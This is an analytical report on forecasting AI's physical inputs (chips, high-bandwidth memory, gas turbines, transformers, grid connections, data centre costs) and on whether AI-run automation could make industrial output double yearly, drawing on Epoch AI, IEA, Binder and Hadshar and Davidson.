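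The four forecasts that used a trend in one quantity to predict another failed more seriously, because each conclusion was wrong even where the trend held. Cleantech investors inferred the profits of panel makers from the price of panels, and RethinkX inferred the number of cows from the cost of protein. Forecasters often make this mistake when they assume that a growing technology will replace an older one. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the example of British railways, which both supporters and opponents expected to replace horses. The number of horses kept rising until 1905, because people and goods still had to get to the station.

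The table can't give a failure rate because its cases are not a random sample. Most are included because they are famous, and forecasts become famous by being bold or spectacularly wrong. The table would leave out an engineer who correctly predicted in 2000 that steelmaking would improve by 1% or 2% a year, so it makes forecasting look worse than it is. Moore's forecast, by contrast, is famous because it was right, and many failed forecasts about computers have been forgotten.

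Five of the eleven cases also concern solar power, so they are not independent. If governments had stopped supporting solar in 2010, the IEA's forecast would look much better and several of the others much worse. The sequencing case is a hindcast that starts from the fastest four years on record, so it was bound to fail. Some verdicts also depend on the rule's thresholds. Solar output doubled every 2.9 years between 2015 and 2025, 69% of the rate Kurzweil forecast and just above the two-thirds needed to pass. If the rule had required 75%, his forecast would have failed on rate as well.

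## Which physical inputs of AI improve like chips, and which do not?

Forecasts of AI's growth depend on the chips, memory, electricity, grid equipment, buildings and labour needed to train and run AI models. Of the large inputs, only the chips that do the arithmetic have recently become much cheaper for the same performance. Memory and gas turbines became more expensive in 2026, and transformers and grid connections take years to get. A data centre needs all of these at once, so whichever arrives last can hold up the rest.

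### Computing grows faster than the electricity behind it

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Electricity use has grown more slowly. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

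| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train leading language models | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Computing power of the largest single site | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres (2025) | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Computing per dollar spent on AI chips | 49% | 1.7 years |
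| Computing per watt of leading AI supercomputers | 34% | 2.4 years |
| Electricity used by all data centres (2025) | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Gas turbine output of GE Vernova (planned, to 2030) | about 11% | about 7 years |

The rate for the largest site comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The last row shows a plan by the American turbine maker GE Vernova to go from 20 to 30 gigawatts of turbines a year. EUCI, a training company for the power industry, reported the plan.

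Better chips account for less than half of the growth in computing power. If each dollar buys 49% more computing every year and total computing sold grows 2.5-fold, spending on chips must be growing about 68% a year. That is consistent with the IEA's forecast that the largest technology companies will raise capital spending by 75% in 2026, from more than $400 billion in 2025. The 2.5-fold rate therefore depends on spending as well as chip improvement, and it can fall quickly if companies stop raising their budgets.

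The same division works for power. If the computing capacity sold grows 2.5-fold a year and computing per watt grows 34%, the power that newly sold chips draw grows about 1.9-fold a year. The electricity used by AI-focused data centres grew more slowly than that in 2025, partly because a chip installed in December uses almost no electricity that year. A forecaster of next year's electricity use should look at the chips already on order.

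### Logic chips

Logic chips do AI's arithmetic. An annual gain of 49% in computing per dollar means the same computing costs 33% less each year, close to the 39% annual fall in cost that Farmer and Lafond recorded for transistors.

The gains came in spurts. Epoch AI found that computing per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. After 2012, sequencing costs also fell mainly when laboratories brought in new machines. The estimated trend in computing per dollar therefore depends on the period measured, ranging from almost no improvement before mid-2024 to implausibly fast improvement afterward.

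A range reflects the uncertainty here better than a single line. The record starts in 2023, so it contains only three yearly changes, and Farmer and Lafond's error formula divides by zero when there are three.

We can avoid this by borrowing the noise, K, from other technologies, which removes the formula's correction for estimating it. K rises by about 0.76 for every unit of improvement rate, and the rate here is 0.40 on a logarithmic scale, so K is about 0.30. For five years ahead,

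expected squared error = K² · (τ + τ²/m) = 0.092 × (5 + 25/3) = 1.22

The typical error is the square root of this, 1.11, or a factor of three. The trend implies that the same computing will be 7.3 times cheaper in five years, with a range of 2.4 to 22 times. If chips were only as noisy as solar panels, with K at 0.15, the range would be about 4 to 13 times. Even that range is wide for a company deciding whether to sign a 20-year lease on a building.

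### High-bandwidth memory and packaging

An AI chip combines logic with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data. Joining the two requires a complex process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimated that between early 2024 and late 2025, memory rose from 52% to 63% of what chip designers spent on components, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Logic stayed at about 13% to 14%, so even free logic would reduce the cost of components by only about 14%.

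Spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for two-thirds of the increase. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI*, the leading processors had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. High-bandwidth memory also takes three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for AI displaces three gigabytes of ordinary memory that could have gone into phones and computers.

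Packaging limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, and by the end of that year memory had become the tighter limit. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Bringing a new chip factory into operation takes about two years. If demand grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows about sixfold in that time, so a factory built for today's demand would be far too small when it opened, but building for six times that demand could bankrupt the manufacturer if growth stopped.

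The shortage spread to products unrelated to AI. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises December forecasts by the market researcher IDC. Supply agreements and AI orders have taken up about half of the world's capacity for the two main kinds of memory. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost 28.7% more in 2026 and another 16.5% more in 2027, reaching $682.

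Part of that rise comes from people buying fewer cheap phones, which raises the average price even if other phones cost the same. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones costing under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. It also expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10% to 30%.

IDC has revised its forecasts repeatedly. In August 2026 it expected smartphone shipments to fall 16.7% that year (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). By December it expected a fall of 14%, but it had cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones. In 2025 IDC thought the shortage could last until at least late 2027. It now expects relief in the second half of 2028, and some industry sources say 2029 or 2030. Analysts expect no rebound in computer sales even if demand from AI cools (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*).

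The rise in battery prices in 2026 is the closest earlier case to the rise in memory prices. Both products have a long record of falling costs, and both became more expensive when demand exceeded what factories could make. But battery packs rose only 5%, while memory rose about tenfold. One likely reason is that AI companies will pay almost any price for memory because their very expensive chips are useless without it, whereas carmakers sell fewer cars when batteries are expensive. A tenfold price rise does not mean that memory costs ten times as much to make, so the price can fall a long way once new factories open.

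Chip factories also need inputs that do not improve like chips, such as helium, which cools their machines and has no good substitute. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. Since then, manufacturers have been using up their stocks and relying on other suppliers.

### Gas turbines and batteries

Data centres mostly buy electricity from the grid, but many American developers now want their own gas-fired plants. Gas plants are already fairly close to their physical limit on efficiency, so turbines have little room to improve. The number of turbines that a few manufacturers can make limits how quickly developers can build these plants.

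In October 2026 GE Vernova said that its 2026 gas turbine orders would cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company shipped 5 gigawatts in the third quarter and signed orders and reservations for 11. It then had 122 gigawatts under contract, about six years of shipments at that rate, and customers had started reserving 2032 deliveries. According to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), three months earlier the company had 116 gigawatts under contract and was taking reservations for 2031. The wait for a turbine therefore grew by about three months or more in that time.

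The 50% is an estimate for orders that GE Vernova has not finished booking, and it depends partly on which turbines customers choose. AI is also only part of the cause. About 80% of the company's hundred or so gas customers are traditional buyers such as utilities, and 20% are buying for data centres. These are shares of customers, so they don't show how much capacity each group ordered.

Other manufacturers are adding capacity too. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) puts waiting times for turbines at three years or more. Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market as Equipment Crunch Widens Supplier Field*). But an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas said that GE Vernova's expansion to 30 gigawatts a year depends on firm orders. Manufacturers have good reason to be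 cautious, because a turbine factory built for a boom that ends in 2030 would be mostly idle afterwards.

Turbines resemble large reactors more than solar panels. Their cumulative production doubles so slowly that learning can lower the price only slightly each year, far too little to offset a 50% rise in a single year.

On-site plants also need spare turbines, because a single site cannot cover for a broken generator the way a grid can. The IEA estimates that developers have to install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs. It expects on-site gas plants to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but when it checked satellite images, land clearing or construction had started at only about a fifth of the projects.

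Batteries are the exception among energy inputs because they have a strong record of falling costs. The power draw of AI servers can swing by more than half of their rated power within a second, and batteries smooth these swings. The IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Batteries make a grid connection easier to run, but they store electricity rather than generate it.

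### Transformers and grid connections

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity so that a site can take power from a high-voltage line. The IEA says the average wait for one is two to three years and prices are rising. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production by 50% by 2030, which is perhaps 10% a year. Large transformers are heavy, partly custom-built machines full of copper and steel, so materials keep their minimum cost high.

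A connection to the grid can take five to ten years in many places, longer than any other input. Like permits and inspections for home solar systems, each connection is a separate job that can't be done in a factory.

The length of the grid connection queue is a poor guide to demand. In Texas, requests to connect large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026, while the state's record demand is 85 gigawatts. Developers often apply in several places for one project and later drop most of the applications, and the IEA warns that the share that will be built is uncertain. Extrapolating the queue would repeat Kurzweil's mistake with solar capacity.

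Total electricity demand has grown far less than the queue. American demand rose 2% in 2025, with data centres responsible for about half of the increase, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. The agency expects a rise of close to 2% again in 2026 (*Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, 2026). That is a modest rate for a country, but a single gigawatt project can double the load on the local lines in its county.

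Local opposition can stop a data center from being built. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion.

### Buildings, cooling and labour

Epoch AI estimates that builders can complete a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing equipment accounts for $30 billion of this, and the other $14 billion covers electrical and cooling equipment, the building, construction workers and land.

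Data centre designs keep changing because the chips do. Power per server rack rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold rise by 2027, when one rack the size of a refrigerator could draw as much power as 65 households. Air can't carry away that much heat, so builders now pipe liquid to the chips, which adds 7% to 10% to construction costs. The Information, a technology news site, lists installing water cooling among the causes of delay at new data centres, along with turbines, grid connections, local approval and getting the chips to run.

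Each new chip forces changes in a data centre's cooling, wiring and floors, so builders can't repeat one design for long enough to make it much cheaper. Costs fell more for large solar farms because their rows of panels stayed nearly the same from year to year. Data centres might get cheaper in the same way if rack designs stop changing so much, but construction also needs electricians and pipefitters on site, and their wages tend to rise when every developer is hiring.

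Epoch AI's estimate of the annual cost of a data centre fell from $10.8 million to $8.5 million per megawatt. The newer figure is for a site ten times as large, with different servers and updated prices, so the drop is weak evidence that construction got cheaper.

### The cost of a whole data centre

The savings from cheaper chips depend on chips' share of the total cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. To combine these, it converts each purchase into a yearly charge based on how long the purchase lasts and the cost of capital. A dollar spent on servers costs 24 cents a year, and a dollar spent on a longer-lived building costs 13 cents. On this basis, the site costs $8.5 billion a year, of which servers account for 60%, or about $5.1 billion.

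The site uses about 7.1 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, including 14% extra for cooling and other overheads, with equipment running at 71% of full power on average. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $590 million, or 7% of the total.

In this example, a fixed amount of computing initially costs 100 a year, with 60 for servers and 40 for everything else, and the server cost falls 33% each year.

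| After five years | Servers | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Everything else costs the same for each unit of computing | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Everything else costs the same for each gigawatt, and chips do 34% more per watt each year | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| As above, but everything else gets 10% dearer each year | 8 | 15 | 23 |

If servers become more than seven times cheaper and nothing else changes, the total cost of a given amount of computing falls only by about half. This calculation is often used to show that slow inputs hold back fast ones, but it is too pessimistic because it leaves out chip efficiency. Buildings, transformers and turbines cost a certain amount per gigawatt, and more efficient chips do more computing with each gigawatt. If efficiency also keeps improving at 34% a year, the same building holds 4.3 times as much computing after five years,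 and the total cost falls to about a sixth. Higher efficiency made solar panels cheaper in the same way.

The example is still much simplified. "Everything else" includes network equipment, whose cost probably depends more on computing than on power. Chip efficiency may also improve more slowly than assumed, since the IEA describes the gains as gradually slowing. If chip prices fell 2.4-fold to 22-fold, the range found above, the total in the third row would be between 12 and 34.

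Fast improvement also makes existing chips obsolete sooner, which raises annual costs. In Epoch AI's model, the site costs about $7 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts seven years and about $13 billion if it lasts three. A company that replaces its chips often to get the newest ones loses part of the saving.

Turbines and transformers add little to the cost of AI, but a lack of them can stop a site from opening, which helps explain why companies pay so much for turbines. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives estimates by the research firm Bernstein, in which generators and turbines make up about 6% of the cost of a data centre, transformers 5% and cooling 4%. A 50% rise in the price of turbines would add 3% to the cost of the site, or about $1.1 billion, while leaving its servers idle for three months would cost about $1.3 billion.

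### How forecasts of clusters and power turned out

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* judged that companies would probably be able to train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by 2030, and that power was likely to limit them first, followed by chip manufacturing. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* reports Epoch AI's estimates that a training run of this size would need as much computing power as 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that manufacturers would produce the equivalent of about 100 million H100s by 2030.

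Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made bolder forecasts in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* described a cluster of 1 gigawatt and 1.4 million H100 equivalents in about 2026. The essay's timetable continues with 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 100 gigawatts in 2030.

The other two forecasts date from April 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extended past growth from a leading machine of about 300 megawatts to one of 9 gigawatts in June 2030. The IEA expected data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025).

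| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024: a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is feasible by 2030 | Largest known run, 5 × 10²⁶ | On course |
| Epoch AI, 2024: power limits growth before chips do | Memory limited server production in early 2026 | Doubtful |
| Epoch AI, 2024: 100 million H100 equivalents by 2030 | More than 15 million sold, with sales growing 2.5-fold a year | Probably too low |
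| Aschenbrenner, 2024: 1 gigawatt in 2026 | About 1.1 gigawatts by mid-2026 | Right |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: 10 gigawatts in 2028 | Largest site expected in early 2028 is far smaller | Probably too high |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025: 9 gigawatts in 2030 | Ahead of the implied path | Too low so far |
| IEA, 2025: 945 terawatt-hours in 2030 | 485 in 2025 | On course after one year |

Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible, which is 400 times larger than the largest known run. Epoch AI identifies that run as Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP 3.7 years later, in early 2029. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100 equivalents. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, a single site will have 20 million, 13 times as many, also in early 2029.

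Growth may already be slowing, though. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. If no site beats it, the record will have doubled in about 11 months instead of seven. At that pace, the record would reach 20 million in 2030, with little room for delay.

Epoch AI's estimate of chip production was probably too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts more than 15 million H100 equivalents sold in total. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so about 10 million of those were sold that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million around the end of 2027. The memory shortage could delay that, but probably by no more than about a year.

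Aschenbrenner's projections for 2026 were right. By mid-2026, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts, but only 700,000 H100 equivalents, half of what he expected for that much power. Colossus 2 then passed his figure for computing as well. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, from mid-2026, rates his projection for the growth of computing as on track and says that investment has grown faster than he projected.

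His later dates look much harder to meet. The 15 million chips in Epoch AI's count would draw a little over 10 gigawatts, so Hyperion's 3.7 million would draw about 2.5 gigawatts before overheads, and less with newer chips. The IEA cites analysts who estimate that memory makers can supply at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027, so one 10-gigawatt cluster would take at least 40% of a year's world supply. A 100-gigawatt cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, almost as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030, so it would be very surprising if anyone built one by then.

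The 2025 extrapolation was too low. Going from 300 megawatts in March 2025 to 9 gigawatts in June 2030 means growing about 1.9-fold a year, which gives roughly 0.7 gigawatts by mid-2026, when the largest site had 1.1 gigawatts. A forecast based on waiting times for grid connections would have been even lower. If every developer had to wait five to ten years for power, nobody who started in 2024 could have opened a gigawatt site before 2029. Developers instead found places with spare capacity or generated their own power, and finished in about two years. Average waiting times are a poor guide to the few sites that matter most, because their owners can choose where to build and pay to go first.

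The IEA's forecast has held up, but only against the agency's own estimate of electricity use, which comes from the same model of server shipments. This is weaker evidence than metered use would be. The large cloud companies had not yet published their 2025 figures when the agency made the estimate. The updated forecast of 950 terawatt-hours also requires growth to slow sharply. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to roughly triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year.

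The IEA made the same kind of assumption about solar power and was wrong for decades. This time it can point to specific obstacles, such as the memory shortage and fully booked turbine factories, which solar power did not face to the same degree. It also says demand could exceed its forecast after 2030, once suppliers have built more factories.

### Power, chips or money

Researchers disagree about which of these inputs will limit AI first. Those who expect it to be power cite the waiting times. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* modelled the decisions of companies that build data centres and concluded that "time to power is what matters most", ahead of the energy costs and tax incentives that policymakers tend to emphasise. The cost figures above support this, because doubling the price of electricity would raise a site's annual cost by 7%, while a site without electricity would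 have nothing to sell for as long as it waited.

Power for AI may be easier to find than the queues for turbines and grid connections suggest. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run that would use spare capacity at 23 existing gas plants. Companies would build a smaller data centre near each plant and link the sites with a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Each site would train on its own share of the data and exchange results with the others. The run would need no new turbines and no gigawatt-scale grid connection, but nobody has yet trained a model this way at close to that scale.

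The evidence that chips are a binding limit on AI comes from 2026, when memory prices rose tenfold and stocks nearly ran out. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. But this limit should ease sooner than the others, because a chip factory takes two years to open, while some grid connections take up to ten, and high prices give memory makers a strong reason to build.

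Money could run out before either. The IEA puts the planned capital spending of the leading cloud and AI data-centre companies at $715 billion in 2026, which will absorb almost all the cash their operations generate. Epoch AI calculated that spending by five of them was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. AI companies borrowed about $200 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) argues that current trends can continue until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment among the most likely reasons that they would not, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

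The IEA's forecast implies that spending will level off. The agency expects the world to invest $3.9 trillion in data centres between 2026 and 2030, an average of $780 billion a year, only a little more than those few companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. Anthropic is increasing its spending on computing fourfold a year and OpenAI threefold. The forecast and these growth rates can't both hold for long unless the two companies take over computing that others now use.

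Memory is probably the tightest limit at the end of 2026 and will remain so until about 2028. Power has the longest lead times, so it is the most likely limit after that. It is harder to predict when investors might lose confidence, because lenders can withdraw in weeks.

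## Could AI make physical industry grow as fast as software?

A new memory factory takes about two years to open, and people have to build and staff it. Some researchers think AI could remove that limit by running robots that build factories, power plants and more robots. They estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, compared with once every few decades today. The computing used to train leading language models has grown even faster, doubling about every five months.

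### The industrial explosion

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, call this process an industrial explosion. They published *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) as a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They expect industry to take off later than AI itself and to grow more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a trained model at once, but it would take years to build millions of robots.

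At first, AI would direct human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that software could advise them as they worked. Hadshar and Davidson multiply three gains: workers become twice as productive, better management makes firms three times as productive, and twice as many people do manual work. Together these raise output about tenfold, and the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that this could happen within a few years. The tenfold estimate looks too high because the gains overlap. The best workers often work at the best firms and use the best machines, and advice alone would not give other workers those machines. Ten times the output would also need far more steel and electricity.

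Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that the number of robots could double about once a year with today's technology. One of their estimates starts from American manufacturers, which in 2022 produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of plant and equipment. At that rate, they need about two years to produce as much value as their plant and equipment are worth. Factories that ran day and night under AI management might need a year or less.

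Their other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years to account for building the robot factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's cost.

In the final stage, very small machines would build things atom by atom, and the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks. Hadshar and Davidson point to living things as proof that this is possible. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks.

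Organisms show that no physical law prevents complicated objects from copying themselves quickly, but they are weak evidence about how fast industry could grow. A fruit fly eats food that other organisms grew and makes only more flies. An economy has to copy its mines, power stations and chip factories as well as its robots.

Hadshar and Davidson rely on a learning curve to get from a yearly doubling to a daily one. They expect the cost of robots to halve after one to five doublings of production, a learning rate of 13% to 50%. Their middle value, 21%, is close to the rates for solar panels and batteries. But they extend the curve over about 30 doublings, from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, the number they think 5% of the Earth's sunlight could power.

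By then a $100,000 robot would cost about $100, less than one kilowatt-hour of battery storage costs today. At 50 kilograms each, 100 trillion robots would weigh 5 trillion tonnes, about six times the world's estimated iron ore resources. The cost would almost certainly reach its floor long before that, so the estimate of a yearly doubling deserves much more weight than one of days or weeks.

### How fast can machines make more machines?

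Suppose a plant worth $10 makes $3 of new plant a year, while $1 of the old plant wears out. The net gain is $2, so capital grows 20% a year and doubles in 3.8 years. In general,

growth per year = s · y − d

where y is the yearly output per dollar of plant, s is the share of output that owners reinvest and d is the share of plant that wears out. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + growth). The table changes one or two things at a time in this example.

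| Change to the $10 plant | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Robots, a tenth of the plant's cost, become free | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Equipment never wears out | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Energy and materials take another 50 cents of output | 15% | 5.0 years |
| People consume a third of the output | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Plant runs three times as many hours | 80% | 1.2 years |
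| Same, but it also wears out three times as fast | 60% | 1.5 years |
| Plant runs three times as many hours and new plant costs 18% less | 100% | 1.0 year |

Longer operating hours matter most because they raise output without building more plants. Cheaper robots matter little unless robots make up most of the cost. Delays reduce growth more when growth is fast. If each year's new plants opened a year late, growth of 20% would fall to 17%, but growth of 100% would fall to 62%.

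*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (Binder, 2026) does this calculation for a whole economy. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), started with American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. Binder added each sector's plant and equipment, and their wear, then replaced human labour with robots and computing. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to find such an economy's maximum growth rate.

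| Binder's assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free and plants run their present hours | 1.1 years |
| Robots cost $30,000 each and AI needs computing | 1.2 years |
| Plants also run at the rate they could reach in an emergency | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy also cost more, and new plant opens late | 1.2 years |
| People also consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

To double in 1.2 years, the $10 plant would need to make about $9 of new plant a year while $1 of the old plant wore out. Binder's economy grows faster than the $10 plant because it consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction, with far fewer consumer goods and services than today's economy. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, Binder's economy still doubles in just over two years at present hours.

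Metal supplies would slow industrial growth only slightly. Binder calculates that an economy ten times larger would have to mine ore containing about 0.15% copper, compared with about 0.5% today. That is close to the grade of around 0.1% at which copper stops forming separate minerals and extraction takes at least 100 times as much energy. But aluminium could replace copper in most wiring.

Energy is a harder problem. Building enough plant for an economy four times larger would use up most of the world's oil, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. A LessWrong commenter objected that four hours of battery storage could not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed.

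These figures are for an economy already reorganised for growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates how quickly a planner could convert today's American economy in this way. The bottleneck is electricity and other utilities, which need a lot of physical capital. With realistic building delays, their output takes four to five years to double the first time and about half as long the second time. Doubling electricity output in four years requires growth of 19% a year, whereas American demand rose 2% in 2025.

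### Limits on what intelligence can do

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed five limits on the value of extra intelligence in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Cells, animals and hardware move at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws and people's habits hold back useful technologies, and physics sets absolute bounds.

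But Amodei also argues that AI will work around many of these limits over time, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. He suggests that many talented AI researchers could speed up the main discoveries in biology at least tenfold.

Amodei's limits would affect some parts of the industrial explosion more than others. Binder assumes no new science beyond the AI and robotics needed to replace workers, so slow experiments would not affect a fully automated economy in the model. They would affect the last stage Hadshar and Davidson describe, which depends on machines that build things atom by atom, because nobody yet knows how to make those machines. Missing data could delay the robots, because recording people doing physical work costs much more than collecting text.

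Economists have a different objection. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model an economy that combines physical production, P, with intelligence, I. They assume that the two are complements, meaning that neither can easily replace the other. A simple version with illustrative numbers is

output = 1 / (0.5/P + 0.5/I)

In a model where intelligence and physical production are complements, growth in intelligence alone has a limited effect because the physical work still has to be done. If both start at 1 and only intelligence grows, output follows Amdahl's law and can never rise above 2. If intelligence could easily replace physical production, output could grow without limit. Kording and Marinescu think complements are the more realistic case, and note that falling computer prices added only moderately to economic growth.

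Binder could accept the formula, since input-output tables are even stricter. They assume that a tonne of steel always needs the same ore, power and machinery. The disagreement is about P. Kording and Marinescu assume that robots improve much more slowly than AI, so physical production holds the economy back. Binder assumes that AI can run robots as well as people do physical work, so P grows too. If Binder is right, the ceiling in the model keeps rising.

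Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also considers what happens if a few tasks can't be automated. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. That works if the remaining task is simple, but if it were connecting high-voltage transformers, most of the freed workers would need years of training, and growth would slow in the meantime.

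Demand for goods probably would not run out soon, though a LessWrong reader doubted that people would want so many and asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. After that, growth would need another purpose, such as an arms race.

Chips are another possible bottleneck. In the comments on Part 1, a reader argued that money might not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but conceded that the question needed more work. The tenfold rise in memory prices by early 2026 supports the reader's argument, at least for the early years, because a shortage of even a small input can delay everything that depends on it.

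Binder's figures describe what an economy could do if nearly everyone who controlled resources put them into growth. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum made the fair point that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Binder's main argument about likelihood is that a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than one that banned them, so some country would allow them. Amodei's examples of nuclear power and supersonic flight suggest that governments and the public can hold back a working technology for decades, although both technologies were also expensive.

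### Robots and laboratories in 2026

Robots are getting cheaper. Hadshar and Davidson put the cost of a commercial humanoid robot at $30,000 to $150,000 in 2025. By August 2026 the Chinese company Unitree was selling its G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its Optimus. These prices are not for equivalent machines, since the G1 is the size of a child. They are also weak evidence for an industrial explosion, because Binder's results depend on whether robots can do the work and barely on their price. Binder's examples of what today's systems can do are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

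Humanoid robot production started from a very low base. Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. Making 5 million a year would mean the total ever made had grown at least 50-fold since mid-2025, or doubled every year. The most recent doubling in the number of robots of all kinds took six years. Fast growth in humanoids would not show that robots were building robots, because people could staff the factories, as they did when smartphone and solar panel production grew quickly.

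Science offers an early test of the limits Amodei describes, because AI already helps researchers with everything except the physical work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

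This fits Amodei's point about the speed of the outside world, but a growing backlog does not mean that discovery has slowed. If a laboratory goes from testing 100 of 110 ideas a year to testing 150 of 200, its backlog grows five times as fast, although it tests 50% more ideas. The survey also did not measure whether the untested hypotheses were any good, though Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many seemed worth considering. The scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI, and they judged their own productivity.

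Checking AI output also takes up some of the time saved, and 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it this way. A mathematician can check a proof on a computer, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds automated laboratories, told Hall that these labs are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder. AI-found drugs have run into the same problem in clinical trials.

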